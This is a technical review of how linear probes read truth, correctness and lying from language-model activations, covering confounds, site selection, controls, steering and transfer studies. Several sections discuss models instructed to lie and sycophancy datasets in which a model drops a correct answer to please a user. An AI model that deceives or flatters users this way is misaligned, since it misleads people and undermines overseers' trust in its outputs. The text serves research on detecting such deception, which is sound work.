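To distinguish truth from the verdict, a researcher needs cases in which they differ. A model's sincere mistakes are one source, but they can't separate belief from verdict because the two still match. Instructed lies can separate belief from verdict if the model represents the right answer and outputs the wrong one.

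### Correctness and self-judgement

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, uses mistakes to separate two signals: whether an answer is correct, and whether the model later judges it to be correct. Four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters answered maths problems and questions about which actor played a film role. The experiment had four steps:

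1. Sample eight answers to each question, and keep the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer.
2. Pick one right and one wrong answer at random, and ask the model in a separate turn whether it believes each is correct.
3. Keep the pair only if the model is confident about both answers, with a probability of "Yes" of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3.
4. Read the residual stream at the final answer token, using a run that doesn't include the judging question.

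The models often misjudged their own answers in this sample. Qwen2.5-7B endorsed 75% of its wrong maths answers, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 59% of its right ones.

Lu computed one direction for each signal from the average activations of four groups. Suppose these averages are:

| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | (4, 1) | (−2, 1) |
| Wrong answer | (2, −1) | (−4, −1) |

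The self-judgement direction is the difference between endorsed and rejected answers, averaged over the two rows, which gives (6, 0). The correctness direction is the difference between right and wrong answers, averaged over the two columns, which gives (2, 2). Comparing only answers that are both right and endorsed with those that are both wrong and rejected gives (8, 2), the sum of the two directions. A probe trained only on cases where the two signals agree therefore mixes self-judgement with correctness.

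Lu tested the directions on answers where correctness and the model's self-judgement conflict. A direction that tracks correctness should rank correct answers the model rejected above wrong answers it endorsed, and a direction that tracks self-judgement should do the opposite. The table shows AUROC on conflicting answers from the other subject, averaged over layers between 40% and 80% of the model's depth. The last column shows the results for an ordinary mass-mean probe trained only on correctness labels.

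| Model | Trained on → tested on | Self-judgement direction, predicting self-judgement | Correctness direction, predicting correctness | Mass-mean probe, predicting correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths → films | 0.750 | 0.300 | 0.278 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Films → maths | 0.670 | 0.368 | 0.347 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths → films | 0.823 | 0.222 | 0.206 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Films → maths | 0.572 | 0.434 | 0.433 |
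| Qwen2.5-14B | Maths → films | 0.708 | 0.286 | 0.279 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Films → maths | 0.781 | 0.215 | 0.212 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Maths → films | 0.928 | 0.167 | 0.126 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Films → maths | 0.776 | 0.441 | 0.314 |

The self-judgement direction transfers across subjects in every case. The correctness direction and the mass-mean probe both rank wrong answers that the model judges correct above right answers that it judges incorrect. The change of subject isn't the only cause, because even on held-out questions from the same subject, the correctness direction scored above 0.5 only for Llama-3.1-8B on maths (0.693).

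The gap between the two directions remained after Lu adjusted for the length and average log probability of the answers, and neither random directions nor shuffled labels reproduced it. The directions showed the same pattern on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and TruthfulQA. Across the 16 combinations of model, training subject and test, the self-judgement direction scored 0.544 to 0.823 and the correctness direction scored 0.206 to 0.487.

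Activations can contain information about correctness even when these inversions occur. In the toy example, the correctness direction (2, 2) scores right but rejected answers at −2 and wrong but endorsed ones at 2, because it overlaps with the self-judgement direction. The second coordinate alone would rank them correctly. In Lu's regression on all four groups, right answers also score higher along the correctness direction when self-judgement is held fixed, with standardised coefficients of 0.10 to 0.23. Self-judgement has a larger effect on the same score, with coefficients of 0.35 to 0.69.

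Logistic regression can tilt a probe to cancel this kind of overlap, but only if the training data contain enough conflicts between the two signals. Lu did not test logistic regression, so the result applies most directly to mass-mean probes. The sample excludes questions that a model always answers correctly and questions it is unsure about, so it can't show how often a correctness probe would go wrong in ordinary use.

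In this study, the activations at the answer, read before the judging question, already predict the later verdict, so avoiding judging tokens doesn't solve the problem by itself. These activations may reflect the model's estimate of its own accuracy, but Lu notes that familiarity, fluency or commitment to the answer could produce the same pattern.

### Premises before the statement

Other text in the prompt can change a probe's output even when the prompt doesn't ask the model to judge a statement. Schouten and colleagues placed premises before a statement, added "is correct" or "is incorrect" after it, and applied the probe at the final word. In an example from one dataset, the premise describes a picture of four children playing in water, and the statement is that the children are wet. The other dataset consists of school science questions with supporting facts.

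On the science questions, a logistic regression probe trained on Llama-2-7B without premises gave statements an average probability of being true of 0.50 at layer 16 when they stood alone. The average was 0.78 after supporting premises and 0.24 after contradicting ones. When the prompt called the supporting premises incorrect, it was 0.59.

A probe should respond to a premise that the statement depends on, as with the picture. But premises made of random characters moved this probe as much as the real ones did (an average ratio of 1.04), and unrelated premises had a ratio of 0.90. Including premises in the training data lowered the ratios to 0.52 and 0.58. For Llama-2-7B on the science questions, Schouten and colleagues found no layer where the probe ignored the premises and still classified statements better than chance.

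They also shifted the premises' activations along the truth direction in layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B. Moving supporting premises towards "false" lowered the probability of the statements that followed by up to about ten percentage points. The model apparently uses the direction when it relates one sentence to another, so a false sentence earlier in a conversation could affect the readout of a later one.

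In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) found that probes trained on single statements worked quite well on short conversations that ended in a lie, but transfer across formats in general appeared to be harder. A probe that works well on isolated statements therefore may not work well on a chat log.

### Models told to lie

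Campbell and colleagues instructed LLaMA-2-70b-chat to lie about statements that a smaller model had judged correctly with high confidence. They began the model's reply with words such as "The statement is definitely", so that the next token would be "True" or "False". Without this opening, the model often placed filler words before "True", which distorted the results. With the best prompts, the model answered correctly more than 95% of the time when told to be honest and less than 5% of the time when told to lie.

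The researchers trained linear probes on each attention head's output at the last token, using the truth of the statement as the label. They then tested probes from honest runs on lying runs, and vice versa. In the early to middle layers, many probes transferred with up to 90% accuracy. After about layer 23 of 80, accuracy fell to as low as 10%, and the probes from honest and lying runs pointed in opposite directions.

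Campbell and colleagues suggest that the model first estimates the truth and then negates it in layers 19 to 23. When they copied the outputs of attention heads in these layers from honest runs into lying runs, accuracy rose from 2% to 63%. Copying only 46 selected heads raised it to 83% on scientific facts, the topic used to select them. With the same prompt, however, the lying model was only 40% accurate on inventions and 46% on chemical elements.

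The probe results also fit a simpler explanation, that the late layers at the last token encode the verdict the model is about to give. The model answers "True" to true statements in honest runs but to false ones in lying runs. A probe that learned the verdict from honest runs would therefore give inverted results on lying runs, and the model's estimate of the truth could still be intact elsewhere. The patching experiment can't settle this, because it replaced the outputs at the last 25 tokens together.

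Campbell and colleagues expect the earlier layers to hold a representation of truth that doesn't depend on context. But an early-layer probe that detects only whether a city and a country belong together would still work when the model is told to lie, and would fail on negated statements. A test of early layers should therefore combine honest and lying prompts with affirmative and negated statements.

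A later study only partly supports the account of a reversal. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) compared truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. They say their models readily follow the deceptive one, but their results vary widely between models. On simple affirmative statements, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 97% with the truthful instruction to 10% with the deceptive one. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell only to 60%, and Mistral-7B still gave the true answer 92% of the time. A researcher who labels every reply to a deceptive instruction as a lie would mislabel many of them.

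Long and colleagues probed the last token before the answer in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Their probes predicted the "True" or "False" output well under all three instructions. They trained a separate probe for each instruction, and each could learn its own direction, so their results don't show whether a direction learned from honest runs reverses in lying runs.

They also used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. In the Llama model, the average features under truthful and deceptive instructions differed most between layers 10 and 16 of 32, while truthful and neutral instructions gave similar averages throughout. These averages combine true and false statements, so they can't show whether lying merely swaps a feature's values for the two. If a feature is 2 for true statements and 0 for false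 ones, and lying swaps those values, its average over equal numbers of true and false statements is 1 either way. The divergence probably shows where the model represents the instruction itself.

A closer replication would train probes on honest runs and test them on lying runs at every layer, both at the statement's full stop and at the last token before the answer. If the probes' predictions inverted only at the last token, that would suggest that the probes detect the answer the model is about to give. If they also inverted at the full stop, the instruction to lie would have changed how the model represents the statement before it had to answer.

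## Checking a chosen site

A researcher who trains a probe at every site and keeps the best one has partly selected for luck. Even if the high score isn't due to luck, the probe may be detecting a feature that merely correlates with truth in the dataset. The model also may not use what the probe detects when judging a statement.

### How much luck can add

Suppose none of the 1,024 attention heads in a model the size of LLaMA-7B carries any information about truth. A researcher tests a probe on each head with 200 validation examples, half of them true. Each probe is right half the time on average, but its measured accuracy varies with a standard error of

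√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035

The highest of 1,024 independent draws from a normal distribution averages about 3.2 standard errors above the mean. The best head would therefore score about 0.5 + 3.2 × 0.035 ≈ 0.61 by luck. With 1,000 examples, the standard error falls to 0.016 and the best head would score about 0.55. The inflation is smaller for real heads because their errors are correlated.

Li and colleagues tested their heads on about 1,180 question-answer pairs, and the best one reached 83.3% accuracy. Luck can't explain that score, but it can easily reorder heads with similar accuracy. If one head has a true accuracy of 80% and another 78%, the weaker head comes out ahead in about 31% of tests with 200 independent examples. This could affect which heads Li and colleagues chose to intervene on, because they ranked them by validation accuracy.

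The number of examples can also overstate the evidence. The 5,918 pairs come from only 817 questions, and a random split of pairs can put answers to the same question in both the training and test sets. A probe may then score well because a test answer paraphrases one in its training data. Splitting by question removes this advantage.

### Choosing on one split and reporting on another

Choosing the site on one part of the data and reporting its score on another corrects for selection. The effect on the score varies between studies. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) describes probing 12 layers per model for information about a word's characters. The data are split into three folds, and each test fold is scored at the layer with the best average accuracy on the other two. Taking the highest test score instead would have added only 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task.

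The effect was larger in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models of electrical brain recordings. Choosing the layer on validation data rather than test data lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In nine of 36 comparisons, a middle layer seemed to beat the model's output when chosen on test data but did worse than the output when chosen on validation data. These figures may not carry over to language models, but choosing a layer on test data could also produce a false claim that truth is most readable in their middle layers.

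*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports almost no inflation in the scores of probes that predict answer correctness. On Qwen2-7B, the AUROC was 0.910 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.905 with nested cross-validation, which chooses the settings within each training set. But the ordinary figure comes from a probe with a fixed number of dimensions, so the comparison doesn't measure how much picking the best result would raise the AUROC.

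A researcher with little data can choose the layer by cross-validation within the training set, without using any evaluation set. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this and keeps paired examples in the same fold. A researcher can also fix the layer in advance. Sadeghi and Becker chose a depth of about 0.44 before their experiments. In a later sweep over ten depths, this layer's AUROC, averaged over concepts, was within 0.004 of the best in all three models.

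If no untouched data remain, the researcher can at least correct for the number of sites tried. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) does this for probes that detect underspecified questions. Its weakest main result is an AUROC of 0.686 on 423 examples, about 7.2 standard errors above chance. Dividing the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 49 layers gives about 0.001, which requires only about 3.3 standard errors. Luck alone therefore can't explain the result, but the correction doesn't remove the inflation from the score. Inflation doesn't undermine a negative finding, because a probe that transfers poorly even at the layer that best suits the test data would do no better at a layer chosen more fairly.

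A published result should include the whole map of scores by layer and token, because the best score alone doesn't show how much the choice of site matters. A high score surrounded by similar scores is more credible than an isolated peak. The map can also differ between tests. In one experiment in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, AUROC stayed between 0.885 and 0.934 at every layer after the embedding. In another, which tested probes on a domain missing from their training data, only one to four layers came within 0.02 of the best. A researcher who wants a probe to work on new topics should therefore map its scores on new topics too.

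### Controls and what failure looks like

A site that survives on fresh data may still carry something other than truth. The following controls test for the likeliest alternatives.

| Control | What the researcher does | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Trains the probe on randomly permuted labels and tests it on the real ones | A score clearly above chance |
| Text-only classifier | Trains a simple classifier on the words or length of the text | The classifier does about as well as the probe |
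| Probable but non-factual text | Applies the probe to texts that make no factual claim and end in a likely or unlikely word | The probe separates likely from unlikely endings |
| Negated statements | Adds "not" to each statement and reverses the labels | An AUROC near or below 0.5 |
| Tokens before the truth value is settled | Reads "in" instead of "France" or the full stop | An AUROC above 0.5, or confident scores |

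The procedure for shuffling labels in the table follows *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which leaves the activations and the test labels unchanged. If the probe scores above chance, either the real labels still reach it somehow or the researcher has misjudged the chance level. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports probes that pass this test. They sort prompts into three classes according to the evidence each prompt contains, with accuracies of 0.69 to 0.91 across 13 models. After shuffling, the average accuracy is 0.332, almost exactly the chance level of one third.

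Passing this test is weak evidence that a probe detects truth, because shuffling the labels breaks their link to every feature of the text. A probe that detects only answer length would pass just as easily.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a stricter version, in which each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever it appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For city statements, a researcher could give every city a random label and use the same cities for training and testing. A probe with 95% accuracy on truth and 90% on the random labels has a selectivity of only five percentage points. This can happen even with a linear probe, because 4,096 weights are usually enough to fit arbitrary labels for 1,000 cities.

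Probes that train on many tokens also need a control for position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes on activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning to predict whether copying an activation into another run will lead to the right answer. Copying succeeds more often for activations from early positions, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. A pooled truth probe could benefit from the same test, since errors may be more common late in a long reply.

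For a mass-mean direction, the researcher can also compare the score with those of random directions as a control. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) recommends dividing the difference by the spread of the control's scores. If random directions have a mean AUROC of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a score of 0.7 is four standard deviations above the mean. If the standard deviation is 0.15, the same score is only 1.3 standard deviations above the mean, which is unremarkable.

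### What the text alone gives away

Text-only classifiers can do surprisingly well. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) reports that word count alone gives an AUROC of 0.970 on 10,000 answers from HaluEval, a benchmark for detecting invented content. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 on these answers would do worse than that. Word count works because the faithful answers are mostly short names, while the invented ones are long sentences.

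A common text-only baseline is a classifier that uses TF-IDF, which represents a text by its words and gives more weight to words that are rare in other texts. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), such a classifier predicted whether a response tells the user what they want to hear. It scored within 0.01 to 0.03 of the activation probe on Gemma-3-12B-IT and within 0.03 to 0.08 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probe's high score on this data is therefore weak evidence that it detects anything beyond the wording of the response.

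A probe and a text classifier can get the same score from different information, so a tie doesn't show what the probe has learned. *PARALLAX* (2026) nevertheless treats a detector that beats its text baseline by less than 0.05 as explained by surface differences. Its baseline also compares the wording of an invented answer with that of the reference answer, and a probe never receives the reference answer. After a tie, it makes sense to test the probe again on data where the text classifier fails.

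The text classifier must also be too simple to encode the facts. A fine-tuned language model may encode that Paris is in France, so its success would not indicate a flaw in the dataset. A classifier that only counts words contains no such facts. On Marks and Tegmark's city statements, it should do no better than chance, because true and false statements mention the same cities and countries equally often.

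### Likely text, negation and early tokens

To separate truth from probability, Marks and Tegmark had LLaMA-13B generate 10,000 texts of up to 100 tokens, each ending in either the most likely or the 100th most likely next token. The final token doesn't complete a factual claim, so a probe trained on these texts learns to detect likely text. Such probes did well on a dataset of statements like "The Spanish word 'nariz' means 'giraffe'", where truth and log probability have a correlation of 0.95. They did worse than chance on some other datasets, where true statements tend to be improbable. The truth probes did not fail in this way, so the LLaMA-2 models must represent something about truth beyond how likely the text is.

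Negated statements can show whether a probe is tracking likelihood or simple association instead of truth, because a probe for either one ranks false negated statements above true ones. For the negated Spanish statements, the correlation between truth and log probability is −0.89. Adding negated city statements to the training data improved Marks and Tegmark's probes mainly on the negated Spanish statements. The test set should therefore include negated statements on a topic absent from the training data.

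Probing a token before the truth value is settled gives a baseline that should contain no signal. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) uses this control for grammar. Its probes separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences at the word that determines grammaticality and at the end of the sentence, but not at the token just before that word. For statements about cities, the causal mask means that a true and a false statement about the same city must get the same probe score at "in". If a probe at "in" scores above 0.5 on a test set, the subjects predict the label, perhaps because the true statements are about more famous cities.

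Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that last-token probes give confident scores at early tokens. This is a different kind of failure, because a probe can give every statement a 95% probability of being true at "in" and still have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 there.

A similar check uses Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's statements about invented places, which a probe should not confidently classify as true or false. They generated the names from letter sequences common in real ones, then removed any they found in a geographical database or on the web. Of 500 generated city names, 219 remained.

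### Testing whether the model uses the site

A probe can pass all these controls at a site that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model uses the site, researchers steer the model along the probe's direction and measure how the output changes.

Marks and Tegmark steered LLaMA-2 models on a prompt about Spanish words. The first two lines label "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'" as false and "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'" as true. The third line contains a new statement and stops just before its label. They added the probe direction θ to the vectors at the end of this statement, the group that their patching experiment had located. They scaled θ so that the shift would give an average false statement the same probe score as an average true one.

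Their measure is the normalised indirect effect (NIE). Let PD be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), with a superscript + for true statements and − for false ones, and let an asterisk mark the steered runs. For turning false statements into apparently true ones,

NIE = (PD⁻* − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻)

For the opposite change, they subtract θ from true statements and swap the plus and minus signs in the superscripts. Suppose PD is −0.6 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and steering raises PD for the false ones to 0.1. The NIE is then 0.7 / 1.4 = 0.5. An NIE of 0 means steering has no effect, and an NIE of 1 means the model treats false statements as it normally treats true ones.

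| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" only | Mass-mean | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
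| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The probes trained on statements about cities and their negations classify the Spanish statements about equally well, but on LLaMA-2-13B the mass-mean direction has roughly twice the effect of the others or more. Classification can also improve while steering gets worse. Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the probes more accurate on the Spanish statements, but it reduced the mass-mean direction's effect on the 13B model from 0.71 to 0.26 when steering one way and from 0.79 to 0.53 when steering the other way.

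Part of the gap between the two kinds of probe comes from the scaling rule. Under this rule, θ for a mass-mean probe is the full difference between the class averages. For a logistic regression probe, θ is the projection of that difference onto the probe's direction, which is shorter whenever the two directions differ. If they are 60 degrees apart, the shift is half as long and moves a false statement only a quarter of the way along the line between the two averages. A low NIE can therefore mean either that the model doesn't use the direction or that the shift was too small.

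The mass-mean direction from likely text has NIEs of 0.70 and 0.54 on LLaMA-2-13B, although that data doesn't consist of true and false statements. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the direction works because truth and likelihood nearly coincide in the Spanish statements. A successful intervention on these statements therefore doesn't prove that a direction encodes truth. Steering on the negated Spanish statements would be a better test. If the model's verdict depends on truth there, a likelihood direction should be much less effective at shifting it as intended.

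### Training directions to switch the answer

Marks and Tegmark took a direction from a probe and then tested its effect on the model. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, trained directions for their effect from the start. They asked Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple statements about cities, chemical symbols and animals. The training searched for a direction r with three properties:

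- Adding r to the activations for a false statement makes the model answer "Yes".
- Removing r from the activations for a true statement makes it answer "No".
- Neither change has much effect on the model's replies to unrelated instructions.

Removing a direction of length 1 from a vector x means subtracting the part of x that lies along it:

x′ = x − (r · x) r

Removing the direction r = (1, 0) from x = (3, 4) leaves x′ = (0, 4). Yu and colleagues measured the answer switching rate, the share of correctly answered prompts that the model answers wrongly after this removal. They trained a direction at each layer and at each of the last five tokens. The rate rose sharply between 0.60 and 0.75 of the model's depth and fell in the very last layers. The effect was strongest at the final token.

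This region is deeper than the sites that work well for reading. Sadeghi and Becker's probes were already close to their best at 0.44 of the depth, though in different models. This may be because truth becomes readable first and the model turns it into a verdict later. The experiment can't confirm this because it removes the direction at every layer and token, so the layer profile shows where training finds an effective direction but not where the model uses it.

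The directions may also control the model's verdict rather than its representation of truth. The last five tokens may all have belonged to the chat template, and so not included the statement's full stop. A direction that only made "No" more likely could flip the verdict on every true statement and get a perfect score. Asking the model to answer "No" for true statements and "Yes" for false ones would distinguish the two possibilities.

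Yu and colleagues then searched for several directions at once, at right angles to one another. They call the set of all combinations of these directions with non-negative weights a truth cone, and they tested 64 random combinations from each cone. The table shows the answer switching rate in percent.

| Model | 1 direction | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
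| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

They write that more dimensions generally improve the intervention, but in the table no model does better with several directions than with one. The table does show that in the larger models, many different directions can switch the answer. Finding five effective directions doesn't necessarily mean that truth has five dimensions, because removing a direction sets the coordinate along it to zero, which may be far from its normal range. Suppose true statements average 6 along some direction and false ones 5. Removing that direction moves a true statement well past the false ones, so it could change the answer even if the model barely uses the difference between 5 and 6.

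### The best direction for reading and the best for steering

Sadeghi and Becker studied the mismatch between detection and control, which also appeared in Galeone and colleagues' work on Gemma, more systematically with a family of directions that runs from a probe to the mean difference:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the class averages, Σ is the covariance within the classes, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction that puts little weight on noisy coordinates, as a good probe should. A very large λ gives the direction of the mean difference.

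Suppose the class averages differ by (2, 1), and the variance within each class is 4 in the first coordinate and 0.25 in the second. With λ = 0, the direction is (0.5, 4), so the probe relies mainly on the second coordinate, where the noise is low. Pushing a false statement's activation along this direction mostly changes the second coordinate, but true and false statements differ more in the first, so most of the push doesn't make the activation resemble a true statement's.

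Sadeghi and Becker compared all directions at the same level of side effects, measured by how much steering changed the model's next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences. This avoids the problem of unequal pushes in the NIE results. For truthfulness, they measured the steering effect as the change in how strongly the model preferred the true answer to the best false one.

In all three models, different directions were best for reading and for steering, for both truthfulness and sentiment. Probing peaked at an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 when λ was close to the average variance within the classes. Steering worked best at or near the mean difference, where the probing AUROC was 0.60 to 0.89. For truthfulness, the direction near the best probe had 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. The best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probing direction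 in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, although the two ranges of best directions overlapped in four of the 59. This order also held in all six combinations of model and concept when the texts for probing and steering matched.

The angle between the directions explains most of the weak steering. The directions at the probe end have a cosine similarity of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and the limit on side effects allows a push along them only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as one along the mean difference. If only the part of the push along the mean difference counts, the probe near its best should have about a third of the mean difference's effect on truthfulness. This estimate is close to the measured effect in LLaMA (21%) and Qwen (25%), but too low for Gemma (64%).

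These results cover three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, and the truthfulness directions come from the same dataset as their tests. The mean difference isn't always the best choice. With matched texts, the direction near Gemma's best probe steered truthfulness 30% more strongly than the mean difference did, and directions a little further along were stronger still.

A steering test also needs random directions as a control. When Sadeghi and Becker steered LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma towards "unknown", the share of "I don't know" replies to questions with inconsistent wrong answers rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points respectively. Random directions with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points, so some of these answers change under almost any steering.

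If steering along a probe's direction has little effect, the model may still use the site. Before rejecting it, a researcher should also try steering along the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements, and along a few directions between that one and the probe's. All of these directions should come from the same activations and be compared at steering strengths that produce the same amount of side effect.

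## How the readout shapes conclusions about truth and belief

Researchers disagree about whether a language model has one general truth direction or several specific ones. Most of the evidence comes from transfer tests, in which a probe trained on one kind of text is tested on another. Orgad and colleagues concluded from such tests that models encode several distinct notions of truth, while Liu, Chen and colleagues took theirs as a sign that a universal direction exists. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that the findings are compatible because general and specific directions coexist. But the studies also probed different tokens, layers and components, which may explain part of the disagreement.

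### Four transfer studies

The table includes *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, which tested how far probes trained on simple statements transfer.

| | Orgad and colleagues | Liu, Chen and colleagues | *Probing the Geometry of Truth* | Ying and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | Mistral-7b-instruct | LLaMA2-7b-chat | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct |
| Target | Correctness of the model's own answers | Correctness of supplied answers | Truth of statements, then correctness of answers | Truth of supplied statements, and lies |
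| Token | Best one for the test dataset | Last | Last | Average over the response |
| Layer and component | Hidden state at the best layer for the test dataset | Selected attention heads from all layers | Residual stream, layer 12 of 32 | Residual stream, layer 33 of 80 |
| Training data | One dataset at a time | 41 datasets | Simple statements on six topics | One domain, or all of them together |
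| Verdict | Separate notions of truth for different skills | A universal direction may exist | Only capable models have a consistent direction | General and specific directions coexist |

Orgad and colleagues counted a reversed ranking as successful transfer, so an AUROC of 0.2 became 0.8. No score can fall below 0.5 under this rule, so a score slightly above 0.5 is weak evidence of transfer. The transferred probes also rarely beat a detector that uses the lowest logit in the exact answer. On TriviaQA, this detector scored 0.75, compared with 0.85 for a probe trained on the same dataset. Transfer worked better between tasks that need similar skills, such as TriviaQA, HotpotQA and questions about film roles, which all require recalling facts.

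They conclude that the remaining transfer probably comes from information already in the logits. But two detectors can reach the same AUROC by getting different examples right. If combining the probe with a logit-based detector worked better than using either alone, the probe would have to contain information that the logits lack.

Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a probe only on TruthfulQA. It was 82.3% accurate on that dataset but 54.4% on eight others. Training on 41 datasets raised average accuracy on the same eight to 69.2% for logistic regression and 70.5% for a mass-mean probe. Asking the model directly whether an answer was right was 64.8% accurate. The variety of the training data mattered more than its amount, since ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

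Some of this transfer could come from writing style. GPT-4-turbo wrote the false answers for many datasets that had none, so a probe could learn to recognise its style in both training and test data. Style can't explain all of the transfer, because the mass-mean probe also reached 73% on Story Cloze and 71% on CoPA, two tests of everyday reasoning that come with their own wrong answers.

The probes in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* transferred from simple statements to statements joined by "and" or "or", with an AUROC above 0.5 on every topic. They also transferred to question answering, but less strongly. Using a probe to filter Llama-3.1-8B's sampled answers to TriviaQA kept 80.3% of them and raised accuracy from 55.3% to 64.1%, which implies that the probe rejected about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones. Failed transfer may not be the main reason for the weaker results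 on questions, since probes trained on MMLU itself generally had a lower AUROC on MMLU than those trained on simple statements. Another possible reason is that the model doesn't know many of the answers.

Ying and colleagues used five types of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethics. Probes transferred well between them, with an AUROC of 0.99 from definitions to empirical facts, for example. They did much worse on two datasets about lying:

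- In the sycophancy dataset, the model answers a science question and then receives it again from a user who claims expertise and prefers a particular answer. If the model abandons its original answer for the user's, the reply counts as a lie. If the user prefers the original answer and the model repeats it, the reply counts as honest.
- In the expectation-inverted dataset, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest. True statements count as lies because they violate the user's expectation.

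Probes trained on other kinds of truth scored about 0.55 on these datasets. In the other direction, a sycophancy probe scored 0.60 on definitions, and an expectation-inverted probe scored about 0.28 on the five types. We should expect the second probe to score below 0.5, because its training labels are the reverse of literal truth.

### What the readout could explain

The choice of layer may explain why probes transfer to negated statements better in some models than in others. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* trained probes on affirmative statements about each topic and tested them on the negations, counting transfer as successful if the AUROC was above 0.5, however slightly. By this measure, transfer succeeded on none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The paper concludes that a consistent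 truth direction emerges only in more capable models.

The probes read layer 13 of Llama-2-13B and layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B. Both layers are close to the transition after which a single direction separates true from false for both affirmative and negated statements. The layer-selection criterion therefore picked layers where we would expect mixed results, and the same probes might transfer on all six topics if they read a few layers deeper. In the 70B models, the probes read layer 33 of 80, where the transition may already be over.

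The result for Llama-2-7B could also depend on the token. The paper chose its layers by the variance ratio, which in this model had a clear peak only for the Spanish translations. The massive activations at this model's first full stop could flatten the ratio. The Spanish statements may not have these activations if the tokenizer merges their closing quotation mark and full stop into one token. Removing the largest coordinates and recalculating the ratio would be an easy test of this explanation.

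The rule for selecting a site can also favour one side of the dispute. Orgad and colleagues chose the site that best detects errors within each test dataset, and that site may perform best because of cues specific to the dataset. Ying and colleagues chose their layer, probe and pooling method by how well probes transferred between their types of truth, which favours sites where shared cues are strong. Comparing transfer at every layer on both papers' data would remove this difference.

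Other disagreements would remain even with an identical readout. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested two probes on the same eight datasets, and both probes read attention heads at the last token. Changing only the training data, and the heads selected with that data, raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points.

The two studies also use different kinds of false text. The wrong answers in the study by Orgad and colleagues come from the model's own greedy decoding, so the model found them likely. The false statements in Ying and colleagues' data come from Gemini-3-Pro, and many are easy to reject, such as the claim that a triangle has four sides. A probe that detects implausible text could do well on Ying and colleagues' data and fail on Orgad and colleagues' data, whichever token it reads.

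Training also changes the model. In the base version of Llama-70B, probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction scored 0.74 on sycophancy, compared with 0.62 in the chat version. Ying and colleagues read the same layer in both versions, so the readout can't account for the drop.

### Whether failed transfer rules out a general direction

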